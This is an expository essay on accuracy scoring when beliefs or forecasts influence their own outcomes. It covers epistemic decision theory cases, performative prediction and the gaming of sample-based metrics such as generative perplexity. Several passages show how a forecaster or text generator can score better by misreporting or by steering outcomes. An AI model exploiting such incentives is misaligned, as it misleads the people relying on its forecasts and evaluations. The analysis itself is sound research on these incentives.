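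Bob's outcome is self-generated, but through a belief rather than a report. Nobody pays him for his belief, but many philosophers grade beliefs with the formulas that meteorologists use to grade forecasts. Konek and Levinstein describe this approach, called accuracy-first epistemology, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. It holds that closeness to the truth is the fundamental good in a belief, and that rules of rational belief have authority because following them is a good way to get close to the truth. *Accuracy and the Imps*, a reply to Greaves, gives the quadratic and logarithmic scores as two common measures of closeness. Most of this literature uses the quadratic score, but both scores give the same verdicts on Leap.

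### Three answers for Bob

Suppose Bob's degree of belief that he will succeed is 0.7. His chance of success is then 0.7, so his belief matches the chance. If he had believed 0.2, his chance would have been 0.2, and the two would still have matched. Every degree of belief is a fixed point, so whatever Bob believes, he satisfies the Principal Principle, which says roughly that a person who knows the chance of an event should believe in it to that degree. Most philosophers accept some version of this principle.

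Bob gets a different answer if he asks which degree of belief would be most accurate. If he adopted y, his chance of success would become y, so his expected logarithmic score would be minus the entropy of his belief, as it was for the forecaster with the machine. That score is −0.611 at y = 0.7 and 0 at y = 0 and y = 1. Konek and Levinstein use a quadratic penalty that counts only one of the two squares, so the expected penalty is y(1 − y), which is 0.21 at 0.7, 0.09 at 0.9, and zero only at 0 and 1. If Bob cared only about accuracy, he should make himself certain either that he will get across or that he will fall, since both beliefs would be equally accurate.

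Bob could also hold the chance of success at its present value of 0.7 while he compares beliefs, like a forecaster whose forecast doesn't affect the weather. A belief of 0.9 would then lower his expected score from −0.611 to −0.765, and because the logarithmic score is proper, he does best by keeping his belief at 0.7. If he starts at 0.2 and holds the chance there, a belief of 0.2 gives an expected score of −0.500 and every other belief gives a lower one.

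### A promotion that goes to the doubtful

In Promotion, another of Greaves's cases, confidence lowers the chance of success. Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and she is bad at pretending to lack it. If x is her degree of belief that she will get the promotion, her chance of getting it is 1 − x, so a belief of 0.9 gives her a chance of 0.1. The only solution of x = 1 − x is ½, so ½ is the only fixed point.

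It is also the most accurate belief, even with the effect of the belief counted. Alice's expected logarithmic score is

(1 − x) log x + x log(1 − x),

and the table splits it into its two parts.

| Degree of belief | Chance of promotion | Minus entropy | Minus KL divergence | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.611 | −0.339 | −0.950 |
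| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.325 | −1.758 | −2.083 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

By moving from 0.5 to 0.9, Alice makes the outcome more predictable, which raises her expected score by 0.368 through the entropy term. But her belief is now badly wrong, which lowers it by 1.758. For a small departure d from ½, she gains roughly 2d² and loses roughly 8d², about four times as much. Influence over the outcome therefore doesn't always reward extreme beliefs. It does in Leap because the chance of success equals the belief, so nothing offsets the gain from lower entropy.

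Holding the chance fixed works badly for Alice. When her confidence is 0.7, she knows that her chance of success is 0.3, so she would rather have confidence 0.3. But then her chance would be 0.7, and she would want to return to 0.7. She never reaches ½ unless she starts there.

### Rival decision theories

Greaves treated adopting a belief as an act and accuracy as the only thing the believer wants, which makes Bob's question a problem for decision theory. This approach, called epistemic decision theory, has several versions because decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use when weighing the results of an act. Savage's version uses the person's present probabilities and assumes that the act does not affect them. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each result given that the person performs the act. Causal decision theory uses the probability each result would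 have if the person were to perform the act, so it counts only what the act would bring about.

Bob's belief causes his chance of success, so the evidential and causal theories both favour certainty. They would disagree if his belief were only a sign of his ability. Suppose that a gene fixes both, so that people with a 0.7 chance of clearing the chasm also tend to end up 0.7 confident, and changing their confidence would not change their chance. Before Bob has settled on a belief, learning that he will end up certain would still be evidence of high accuracy, so the evidential theory still favours certainty. The causal theory treats the chance as fixed by the gene, so if Bob knows that it is 0.7, the theory recommends that he be 0.7 confident.

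Greaves objected to Savage's version because its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Konek and Levinstein reply that the right division is the finest one, which settles the truth of every proposition. In Leap, Greaves found both answers appealing, that any belief is acceptable and that only certainty is. But Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, reports that Greaves considered certainty the correct answer, because only extreme beliefs are sure to match the truth perfectly. Greaves thought that a variant of the causal theory handled most cases well, but found no version that gave the intuitive answer in a case called Imps.

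In Imps, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. Each will come out with chance 1 − x/2, where x is her degree of belief that the child in front of her is there. If she believes her eyes, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out, and her best degree of belief about each is also 0.5. If she persuades herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of it. Counting one squared error for each proposition, her expected penalty is 2.5 if she believes her eyes and 1 if she deceives herself.

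The logarithmic score rules out complete self-deception, because a belief of 0 in something true scores minus infinity, but it still rewards a great deal of self-deception. If Emily's belief that the child she sees is there is about 0.06, her total score is −4.16, compared with −6.93 for being certain of it. Greaves took such cases as evidence that the pursuit of accurate beliefs is not what we ordinarily mean by epistemic rationality.

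### Judging a belief apart from its adoption

Konek and Levinstein accept these calculations but deny that they show what it is rational to believe. They start from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and if the detective then writes butter, her record is wrong. An act is good to the extent that it makes the world fit a person's wishes, and a belief is good to the extent that it fits the world.

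They therefore apply causal decision theory to the act of adopting a belief, and Savage's version to the belief itself, adjusted for anything the person knows about the chances. On their account, a person is epistemically irrational only if she prefers, or ought to prefer, some other belief to her own. Emily must believe that the child is there, and Alice must have confidence ½. Bob may have any level of confidence. If his confidence is 0.7, for example, he knows that his chance of success is 0.7, and strict propriety guarantees that no other belief looks better to him.

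They support the distinction by pointing out that one can score any act by the accuracy it produces. Building the Large Hadron Collider made many beliefs more accurate, but refusing to build it would not have meant holding an irrational belief. They argue that making oneself certain in order to score well is also a practical project, even if accuracy is all one wants from it.

On this account, Bob is not in a bad position, but the account gives him no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.2. He must also accept an expected score of −0.611 when he knows that he could have 0. Konek and Levinstein reply that if Bob made himself certain, he would be like someone who wants to give his partner a present she desires, and buys her socks along with a pill that makes her desire socks. The present would match her desires perfectly, but he would have achieved the match in the wrong way.

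Konek and Levinstein also give up the idea that there is always a rational belief to hold. Suppose that Alice's boss is sure to promote her if her degree of belief that she will be promoted is below ½, and sure not to otherwise. Whatever she believes, she ought to prefer a different belief. They accept this and attribute it to her situation, since some situations can make every practical choice irrational too.

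Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, objects to Konek and Levinstein's argument with the example of a car trader. The trader is choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market value, and knows that the new one will lose more of its value once bought. How a car got its value isn't part of what makes it valuable, but the trader should still consider how buying it will change that value. Likewise, if the rules of belief exist to help people acquire accuracy, they should take into account how acquiring a belief changes its accuracy. Bob knows exactly how each belief would change in accuracy if he acquired it. Konek and Levinstein can reply that the rules serve accuracy acquired in the right way, but this is a narrower aim than the one accuracy-first epistemology began with.

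### What the standard formula averages

Carr questions whether the usual accuracy arguments use expected utility at all. The main example closely resembles Leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your confidence that you will succeed. If your earlier confidence in success, conditional on handstands working this way, was 0.5, then conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning from evidence, requires your new confidence to be 0.5. The evidential and causal theories both rule out 0.5 because certainty would be more accurate.

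Yet Greaves and David Wallace had proved in 2006 that planning to conditionalise always maximises expected accuracy. Carr's explanation is that their formula averages a belief's score over all the ways the world might be, including those in which nobody holds the belief, so it ignores any effect of holding the belief.

The result is not an ordinary expected value. If you know what a quantity will be, your expected value for it must be that number. You know that certainty of success would score 0, but if your current confidence is 0.5, the formula gives certainty an average score of −1 under the quadratic score, halfway between 0 and −2, and minus infinity under the logarithmic score. Carr concludes that the formula grades sets of probabilities as mathematical objects, and that nobody has explained why a person should care about those grades.

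Carr nevertheless thinks that a belief of 0.5 is rational, and gives three arguments that the evidence can support a middling belief. You might have good evidence, perhaps from brain scans, that you are the kind of person who stays uncertain in such situations. The teacher's information is also symmetrical between success and failure. And it would be odd if the same evidence supported both complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between. The argument from symmetry works only if Bob has no other evidence, and it favours 0.5 specifically. The other two would allow many degrees of belief.

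Scoring a belief by its distance from the chance, instead of from the truth, would give this permissive result, because all of Bob's options would be perfect. Carr rejects this approach with a case in which your belief always causes the chance to differ from it by 0.5, unless you believe exactly 0.79, in which case the chance is also 0.79. The new score would favour believing 0.79, even though the evidence gives no special support to that number.

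Carr's argument leaves two options, each with a drawback. Those who count the effects of beliefs can still say that rational belief aims at truth, but they must give up conditionalisation in the handstand case and sometimes the laws of probability. Suppose that you will manage the handstand if and only if your confidence is at most 0.5. The most accurate pair of beliefs is then 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, which do not add up to 1. Those who keep the standard formula keep both rules but can no longer explain why anyone should follow them. Carr prefers the second option. In Leap, this option allows Bob's middling belief but doesn't explain why he should settle for less accuracy than he could have.

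### Later replies

Other philosophers have accepted that Bob should be certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011, since updated), James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew both apply causal decision theory to beliefs. Joyce adds that a belief must still look best to someone who has decided on it. With or without that condition, the only credences Bob may hold are 0 and 1. Kurt Sylvan sides with Konek and Levinstein for a different reason. He holds that we should respect accuracy rather than promote it.

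Pettigrew has also tried to explain why the verdicts seem wrong. As Marxen recounts it, people judge a belief by checking whether it fits the evidence, which is much easier than calculating expected accuracy and almost always gives the same answer. The check fails only in bizarre cases where beliefs influence the facts. Marxen doubts that such cases are rare and offers a more ordinary one. Sony must do some unpleasant preparation for a mathematics course, and he will do badly if he skips it. He will prepare unless he becomes too pessimistic about the course, and his history suggests a 50% chance of that.

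A belief of 0.5 that he will do badly seems right for Sony, and its expected logarithmic score is −0.693. A belief of 0.99 would have an expected score of −0.056 if it made doing badly 99% likely. Marxen thinks this case is a better test than Leap, where it is unclear what the evidence supports and people's intuitions are weak. But the case works only if Sony is unsure whether his belief will last. If he knew it would stay at 0.5, he would know that he would prepare, and he should expect to do well.

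Marxen's *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* argues that a belief is rational only if it is sensible to do whatever would be sensible if the belief were probably true. You will almost certainly use your toothbrush again, but if you became convinced that you never would, you would throw it away and make the belief true. Throwing it away would be sensible if you were probably never going to use it again, but it isn't sensible as things stand, so the belief is not rational either. This argument applies to Leap only if Bob has other evidence about what he will believe. If he knows that he nearly always loses his nerve, success is improbable overall, and he should not be confident of it merely because confidence would make it true.

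Antill (2016) reaches the opposite conclusion in a dissertation on self-fulfilling belief, arguing that we ought to believe whatever would be best if true. Although this looks like wishful thinking, Antill maintains that when a belief makes itself true, reasons for thinking the outcome good can also be genuine reasons for thinking it will happen, so Bob should believe that he will get across. The accuracy calculation doesn't favor that belief, because it gives certain success and certain failure the same score. Antill breaks the tie by counting Bob's wish to survive as a reason for belief, which Greaves had excluded from the question.

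## A published forecast that partly shifts the event

Many forecasts fall between the two cases covered so far, the weather, which does not depend on the forecast, and the machine's draw, which depends only on the forecast. A published forecast of a bank run, an election or a traffic jam changes the chance of the event without fully determining it, because people read the forecast and react. If a traffic service predicts an empty road, drivers switch to it and fill it. If a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default and charges her a high interest rate, the rate makes default more likely.

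Economists worried about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before statisticians did. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts could not succeed, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer. Let f(r) be the chance of the event once the forecaster has published the report r, where r can be any probability from 0 to 1. If f is continuous, its graph runs without a break from r = 0 to r = 1, so it must meet the diagonal line on which f(r) = r. A forecast at that point is correct after everyone has reacted to it.

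If f is not continuous, there may be no such point. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above ½, and they suppose that distancing always works. A forecast above ½ is then followed by few infections, and any other forecast by many. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) consider essentially the same f in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the machine learning field of that name. They find that a report of ½ has the lowest squared error, and ½ is also the best report under the logarithmic score. The forecaster's best report therefore expresses complete uncertainty, even though she knows exactly what will follow each possible report.

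Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. They judge a predictive model by its average loss on the data that appear after someone has put the model to use, and they call the model with the smallest such loss performatively optimal. For a probability forecast, the report r is performatively optimal if it maximises

S(r, f(r)).

The report r now affects the expected score in two ways, because it is the forecast being scored and it also influences the outcome. In ordinary forecasting f is constant, and when the outcome is drawn from the forecast, f(r) = r. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a correct forecast exists for any continuous f, but a forecaster who wants a high score won't necessarily choose it.

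### The bank run again

In the bank-run example by Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a run after the newspaper reports r is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The chance of a run is 0.081 if the newspaper rules one out, because some depositors panic anyway, and 0.946 if it announces one as certain.

Among the three correct forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9 tied for the best logarithmic score, but the newspaper can also publish a forecast it knows is wrong. The table adds the best report near each end of the probability range.

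| Reported chance of a run | Chance that follows | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 0.086 | −0.301 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.325 |
| 0.973 | 0.937 | −0.252 |

The report that scores best is about 0.973. It overstates the danger and makes a run more likely than any correct forecast would. Forecasting safety and forecasting a run no longer tie, because depositors react more strongly to changes in high forecasts. Near 0.9, each percentage point added to the report adds about 0.64 points to the chance of a run, while near 0.1, each point taken off the report removes only about 0.4. Under the quadratic score, the newspaper would go further and report that a run is certain.

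### Accuracy against influence

The general condition for the best report follows from the tangent formula, which for a yes/no event gives

S(r, f(r)) = G(r) + g(r) × [f(r) − r].

Here g is the slope of G. Differentiating with respect to r produces g(r) from the first term, and g′(r)[f(r) − r] + g(r)[f′(r) − 1] from the rest. The two copies of g(r) cancel, which leaves

g′(r)[f(r) − r] + f′(r)g(r).

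If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, this must be zero there, so

r − f(r) = f′(r)g(r)/g′(r).

The left side is the error in the published forecast. The term g′(r)[f(r) − r] is the pull towards accuracy. It is positive when the report is below the resulting chance of the event, negative when it is above, and zero when the two agree. The term f′(r)g(r) is the reward for influence. The slope g(r) is how much more a report of r scores if the event happens than if it doesn't, and f′(r) measures how much a higher report adds to the chance of the event. Under the logarithmic and quadratic scores, this term favours reports that make the event easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw the same distinction for predictive models in general, which can achieve a low loss by "learning" the current pattern or by "steering" people towards a pattern that is easier to fit.

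At a correct forecast, the incentive for accuracy is zero, because a very small error barely lowers the expected score under a proper rule. The incentive to influence the event is usually not zero there, so the forecaster can almost always gain by moving slightly away from the correct report.

When the event is more likely than not, she overstates its chance if a higher forecast makes it more likely, and understates it if a higher forecast makes it less likely, as with traffic. Suppose that the only correct forecast is 0.7 and that each percentage point added to the report lowers the chance by a quarter of a point. Her best report under the logarithmic score is then about 0.67, and the chance that follows is about 0.71. She understates the chance because doing so makes the event slightly more likely, and so easier to forecast.

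She has no reason to misreport if f′(r) = 0 at the correct forecast, or if g(r) = 0. The second condition explains why honesty was best for Alice, whose chance of promotion was 1 minus her confidence. Her only correct belief was ½, where success and failure earn the same score, so she gained nothing by making either more likely.

### One event with different amounts of influence

For the logarithmic score, g(r) = log [r/(1 − r)] and g′(r) = 1/[r(1 − r)], so the condition becomes

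r − f(r) = f′(r) × r(1 − r) × log [r/(1 − r)].

Take an event for which 0.7 is the only correct forecast, and suppose that a fraction α of any departure from 0.7 passes through to the chance:

f(r) = 0.7 + α(r − 0.7).

The best report then solves

(1 − α)(r − 0.7) = α × r(1 − r) × log [r/(1 − r)].

This equation has no neat solution for r, but it is easy to solve numerically. For the quadratic score, g/g′ is r − ½, and the best report is (0.7 − 1.2α)/(1 − 2α) until it reaches 1 at α = 0.375. It stays at 1 for larger α.

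| α | Best report, logarithmic | Chance that follows | Expected logarithmic score | Best report, quadratic | Chance that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | −0.611 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.721 | 0.702 | −0.610 | 0.725 | 0.703 |
| 0.25 | 0.772 | 0.718 | −0.603 | 0.800 | 0.725 |
| 0.5 | 0.899 | 0.799 | −0.545 | 1 | 0.850 |
| 0.9 | 0.993 | 0.964 | −0.187 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

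An honest report of 0.7 has an expected score of −0.611 in every row. At α = 0.5, a forecaster who instead reports 0.899 lowers the entropy of the outcome from 0.611 to 0.501, which raises her expected score by 0.110. But her report is also wrong by 0.10, and the resulting KL divergence lowers her score by 0.043. At α = 0.25, the gain is 0.016 and the loss is 0.008.

The last row, with α = 1, is the machine. Every report is correct there, and the factor 1 − α is zero, so the pull towards accuracy disappears and only the reward for predictability is left. Reporting 0 then scores as well as reporting 1. A low report already scores fairly well at α = 0.9, where reporting 0.02 leads to a chance of about 0.09 and a score of −0.363. That is worse than reporting 0.993 but much better than reporting the truth.

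When the forecaster has little influence on the event, she gains little by misreporting, less than 0.001 per forecast at α = 0.1. If she didn't know f and had to compare the two reports by trying them, she would need about 400,000 outcomes with each before the gain equalled the standard error of the comparison. At α = 0.5, she would need about 200. A forecaster who reasons about her own influence doesn't need these trials, so the incentive matters for her at lower values of α than for one who learns only from her scores.

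Under the logarithmic score, the error in the reported probability peaks at about 0.10 when α is a little above one half, then shrinks because the report has little room left to rise. The reported odds, however, are further off at α = 0.9 than at α = 0.25. At α = 0.25 the forecaster reports odds of about 3.4 to 1 when the true odds are 2.5 to 1. At α = 0.9 she reports 152 to 1 when they are 27 to 1, which matters a great deal to anyone who needs protection against the unlikely outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise find that errors in log odds remain high when the correct forecast is close to 0 or 1.

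They nevertheless count this behaviour as an advantage of the logarithmic score. If the event might still fail to happen after a report of 1, that report has an expected score of minus infinity, so the forecaster reports less than 1. The quadratic score has no infinite penalty, and at α = 0.375 the best report under it is 1 when the chance of the event is about 0.81.

### How often honesty is optimal

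Perdomo and colleagues had already found that the optimal forecast under squared error can differ from the correct one. Their example is a coin with two settings. In one setting, the chance of heads after a report r is ½ + μ + ε(r − ½), where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecaster's influence. The correct report is ½ + μ/(1 − ε), but the optimal report is ½ + μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the correct report is about 0.63, while the optimal report is 0.70 and leads to a 0.65 chance of heads.

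Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no other scoring rule closes the gap in every case. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability, there is a function f for which that forecast is the only correct one, yet some incorrect forecast scores higher. The function can even dampen the effect of the forecast, so that a change in the report always produces a smaller change in the outcome's distribution.

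Their proof begins with the machine, which always draws the outcome from the report. Let c be the forecast that is supposed to be correct. Since G is strictly convex, some other forecast r scores higher than c under this machine. Now suppose the machine draws from the report with probability α and from c otherwise. For any α below 1, c is the only correct forecast, and its score has not changed. The score of r falls continuously as α falls from 1, so it is still above the score of c when α is close enough to 1.

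The argument works even for c = ½, where a small change in the report from ½ has no first-order effect on the forecaster's expected logarithmic score. If α is below ½, her best report is ½. If α is 0.75, her best reports are about 0.945 and 0.055, and reporting 0.945 gives the event a chance of about 0.83. Under the quadratic score with α = 0.75, her expected score is −½ + (r − ½)², so the correct forecast, ½, is her worst report.

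Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves both sides of this in a more general setting. A forecaster who may randomise can always find forecasts that match the outcomes they produce, to any chosen tolerance on a chosen collection of tests, however abruptly people react. In the social distancing example, she could choose at random between a forecast just below ½ and one just above it, and many infections would follow half the time. But forecasts that pass every such test can also have the greatest squared error of any available forecast. They may explain none of the variation in outcomes, even when a different forecast would have made the outcomes predictable. Perdomo therefore doubts that matching the outcome is all we should want from a social forecast. One could also conclude that low error is a poor goal when a forecaster can achieve it by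 changing what happens.

To find out whether such examples are rare, Oesterheld and colleagues consider a function f picked at random. They prove that, with probability 1, no report that gives every outcome a positive probability is both correct and optimal. The theorem assumes that the scoring rule is twice differentiable and f is twice continuously differentiable. It also assumes that, at each report, the value of f and its slope in any direction have a joint probability density with a fixed upper limit.

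For a yes/no event, this is because a report of this kind that is both correct and optimal must satisfy f′(r)g(r) = 0, so either g(r) = 0 or f′(r) = 0. A strictly proper rule has at most one report with g(r) = 0, and a random curve f has probability 0 of crossing the diagonal at exactly that point. The curve also has probability 0 of being exactly flat, with f′(r) = 0, where it crosses.

"Almost never" is weaker here than it sounds, because the exceptions include ordinary weather forecasting, where f is flat everywhere. The theorem gives this case probability 0 because a random slope with a density has probability 0 of being exactly zero. So the theorem doesn't apply to forecasts that have no influence, and it doesn't show how large the error is when the influence is slight. It also leaves out deterministic forecasts. If announcing that a bank will certainly fail makes it fail, the announcement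 is correct and gets the highest possible logarithmic score.

### Limits on the error

The condition for the best report also limits its error. If the slope of f always stays between −α and α, the error |r − f(r)| is at most α times the largest value of |g(r)/g′(r)|. The same limit holds if the best report is 0 or 1.

For the logarithmic score, |g/g′| is r(1 − r) × |log [r/(1 − r)]|, which is largest near 0.18 and 0.82, where it is about 0.224. The error is therefore at most about 0.22α. For the quadratic score, |g/g′| is at most ½, so the limit is 0.5α. Oesterheld and colleagues give the logarithmic limit as 0.316α because they measure distance over the probabilities of both outcomes, which multiplies every figure by √2. The ratio depends on the scoring rule, so for yes/no events a rule can be designed to make the limit smaller.

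These limits can be reached. If 0.6 is the only correct forecast and α = 0.5, the best report under the logarithmic score is about 0.824 and the event's resulting probability is about 0.712, a difference of 0.112. Under the logarithmic score, a reader who knows only that a forecaster's influence is at most 0.1 can be sure the published probability is within about 0.022 of the true one, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

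An accurate forecast may still be far from the one an honest forecaster would have made. When α is below 1, there is only one correct forecast, c, for which f(c) = c, and the distance from the best report r to c is at most the error divided by 1 − α. This is because the distance is at most the sum of two gaps. The gap between r and f(r) is the error, and the gap between f(r) and f(c) is at most α times the whole distance. With α = 0.25, the limit for the logarithmic score is about 0.075, but as α approaches 1 the limit grows until it is no longer informative.

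One of Oesterheld and colleagues' constructions shows that the report with the best expected score can be far from the only correct forecast. The chance of the event is 0.024 after a report of 0, rises by 0.97 percentage points for each percentage point in the report until it reaches 0.8, and stays at 0.8 for higher reports. The only correct forecast is 0.8, which has an expected logarithmic score of −0.500. The best report is about 0.005, which leads to a chance of about 0.028 and an expected score of −0.158. Someone who checked this forecaster's record would find an error of little more than two percentage points and no sign that an honest forecast would have made the event almost thirty times as likely.

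### Errors in simulated worlds

To see how close typical errors come to these limits, Oesterheld and colleagues computed the best reports for many invented worlds. They began with yes/no events and the functions used above, f(r) = c + α(r − c), with slopes α from 0 to 1 and every position of the correct forecast c. For both the logarithmic and quadratic scores, the largest error over all positions equalled the theoretical limit for slopes up to one half. For steeper slopes it fell, partly because f approaches the machine's function, for which every report is correct, and partly because no report can exceed 1. Sizeable errors appeared in different parts of the range, including at small slopes.

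They then studied events with five outcomes, using only the quadratic score. For each world they drew five probability distributions at random, one for each outcome that the forecaster could declare certain. If the forecaster instead spread probability over several outcomes, the event followed the average of the five distributions, weighted by the reported probabilities. For example, a report that gave 0.5 to each of the first two outcomes led to the average of the first two distributions. They generated 1,000 worlds and abandoned 52 because the search for the best report took more than two minutes, which left 948.

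| Euclidean distance from the best report | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the distribution that follows it | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| To the correct forecast | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Each distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences across the five probabilities. Moving 0.05 of probability from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.07, so the median error is roughly equivalent to moving five percentage points to the wrong outcome. In a quarter of the worlds, the error was equivalent to moving almost ten points or more.

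The errors were far below the theoretical limit, by 0.404 on average. For five outcomes, that limit is about 0.89 times the greatest factor by which f can stretch a change in the report. A limit that also uses the position of the best report was much closer, with an average gap of 0.064, but one can only calculate it after seeing the report. The error was somewhat more strongly correlated with the distance between the correct forecast and the uniform one (0.41) than with the stretching factor (0.31), which measures the strength of the influence. This fits the formula for two outcomes, where the reward for influence disappears at even odds and grows as the probability nears 0 or 1.

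The average of 0.100 is not a reliable estimate for real forecasters. Drawing the five distributions independently gives the forecaster a lot of power, since declaring one outcome certain may lead to a completely different future from declaring another. The regression line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted implies an average stretching factor of about 0.56, and few published forecasts can move events by half as much as the report changes. However, a forecaster who publishes many related forecasts may have more influence through all of them together than through any one, and the simulations include only single forecasts. The results for five outcomes also do not cover the logarithmic score, which had the smaller limit for yes/no events.

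Real reactions are unlikely to follow a straight line either. The bank run already has a curved f with three correct forecasts, and the curvature decided which end the newspaper preferred. Experiments in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) give some idea of how uneven people's reactions can be. Participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI system predicted their choices. They were not told that the system followed a fixed policy and never updated its predictions. Its accuracy rose significantly over the task when it always predicted two boxes, because participants took both more often, but stayed about the same when it always predicted one.

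Nothing in that experiment was trying to raise a score. To make the optimal reports in this section, the forecaster must influence the event, know how people will react to each report she could make, and choose a report with those reactions in mind. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that she knows f and her employer does not. If he also knew f, he could work backwards from a report of 0.772 to a chance of 0.718, at least until her readers learned to do the same and began to react differently.

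## Judging a forecast by samples drawn from it

Ordinary scoring rules require the probabilities in the report, which some forecasters cannot supply. A weather centre may run its model 50 times with small random differences and publish the 50 results, which meteorologists call an ensemble. Many text generators can write an essay but offer no practical way to calculate its probability. In both cases the outcome y still comes from a distribution q that the forecaster doesn't influence, but the evaluator sees only samples from her report r. In the case of the machine, by contrast, the evaluator could read the report but the outcome was a sample from it.

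### Payment for a single sample

Suppose the evaluator draws one sample x from r, observes the outcome y, and pays s(x, y). Let v(x) be the average payment for the sample x when y follows q:

v(x) = Σ q(y) s(x, y).

The forecaster's expected payment is then Σ r(x) v(x), which is linear in r. It is an average of the values v(x) weighted by her reported probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest v(x). A deterministic forecast of an outcome with the largest v(x) is therefore always among the best reports.

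An honest report can do equally well only if v(x) takes its highest value for every outcome that can occur. To guarantee this for every possible q, the payment would have to ignore x. Ferro reaches the same conclusion for weather forecasts in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*. He calls a score fair if an ensemble does best, on average, when its members come from the same distribution as the weather. The only fair scores for a one-member ensemble are trivial. Averaging one-sample payments over a thousand samples reduces noise but doesn't change the expected payment, so the incentive stays the same.

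Suppose the chance of rain is again 0.7, and the evaluator gives a score of 1 if the sample matches the weather and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is the chance of a match, Σ r(x) q(x), which is also the expected score under the linear rule. An honest forecaster therefore averages 0.58 again, and one who forecasts rain with certainty averages 0.70.

The evaluator might instead score a sample x by log q(x), the logarithm of its probability under the true distribution. This requires knowing q or having a substitute for it. A sample of rain scores log 0.7 = −0.357 and a sample of dry weather scores log 0.3 = −1.204. A forecaster who is certain of rain scores −0.357 every time, which is higher than the honest forecaster's average of −0.611.

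### The reversed KL divergence

The payment log q(x) looks like the logarithmic score with the two distributions swapped, and its expected value splits in a similar way. Write q(x) as r(x) multiplied by q(x)/r(x):

Σ r(x) log q(x) = Σ r(x) log r(x) + Σ r(x) log [q(x) / r(x)] = −H(r) − KL(r‖q).

The ordinary expected score is −H(q) − KL(q‖r), where H(q) is the entropy of the truth. Here the expected score is −H(r) − KL(r‖q), which uses the entropy of the forecaster's own report, as it did with the machine, and swaps the arguments of the divergence.

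| Reported chance of rain | Minus entropy of the report | Minus reversed KL divergence | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.204 | −1.204 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.087 | −0.780 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | −0.116 | −0.441 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.357 | −0.357 |

The reversed divergence is also zero only when r = q, so by itself it would reward honesty. But it barely changes near the honest report, while the entropy changes steadily. If the forecaster moves from 0.7 to 0.9, the change in entropy raises her expected score by 0.286 and the divergence lowers it by only 0.116. Even if she reports complete certainty, the divergence lowers her score by only 0.357, whereas KL(q‖r) would be infinite. The reversed divergence heavily penalises a forecast for producing samples that are rare in reality, but penalises it little for never producing some outcomes that do happen.

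The divergence also determines which deterministic forecast scores best. With the machine, every deterministic forecast scored 0. Here, a deterministic forecast of outcome i has zero entropy and a divergence of −log q(i), so it scores log q(i). The best forecast therefore names the most probable outcome, which can be very unusual when the outcome is a long sequence. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, the most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which almost never happens. A forecaster who always produces that sequence scores −35.7, compared with −61.1 for one whose sequences are indistinguishable from real ones.

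*How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) derives the same formula from how people judge computer-generated text and images. If an observer rates each sample by the log of how probable it seems, and judges probability accurately, the average rating is Σ r(x) log q(x). A model that produced only the most probable item would get the highest average, so Huszár proposed adding the entropy H(r) to reward variety. The sum is −KL(r‖q), which is highest at r = q. However, H(r) is hard to estimate when only samples are available.

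### Text generators rated by another model

Developers of diffusion language models have adopted a measure with this fault. These models generate text by refining many positions at once, instead of adding one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The same text can result from so many different sequences of refinements that developers can't compute its exact probability. They instead generate sample texts and compute the probability of each token under an older model, often GPT-2 Large. The generative perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Lower values count as better, and a value of 20 means that the older model typically gave each token a probability of about 1 in 20.

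Generative perplexity scores a generator's texts with a model R, which takes the place of the truth. For texts of a fixed length, the logarithm of the generative perplexity is H(r) + KL(r‖R), divided by the number of tokens, where r is the generator's distribution. If the generator scored its own texts, only the entropy term would remain. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) points out that the generator with the best possible score always produces the one text to which R assigns the highest probability, and that it beats even a generator that reproduces R perfectly.

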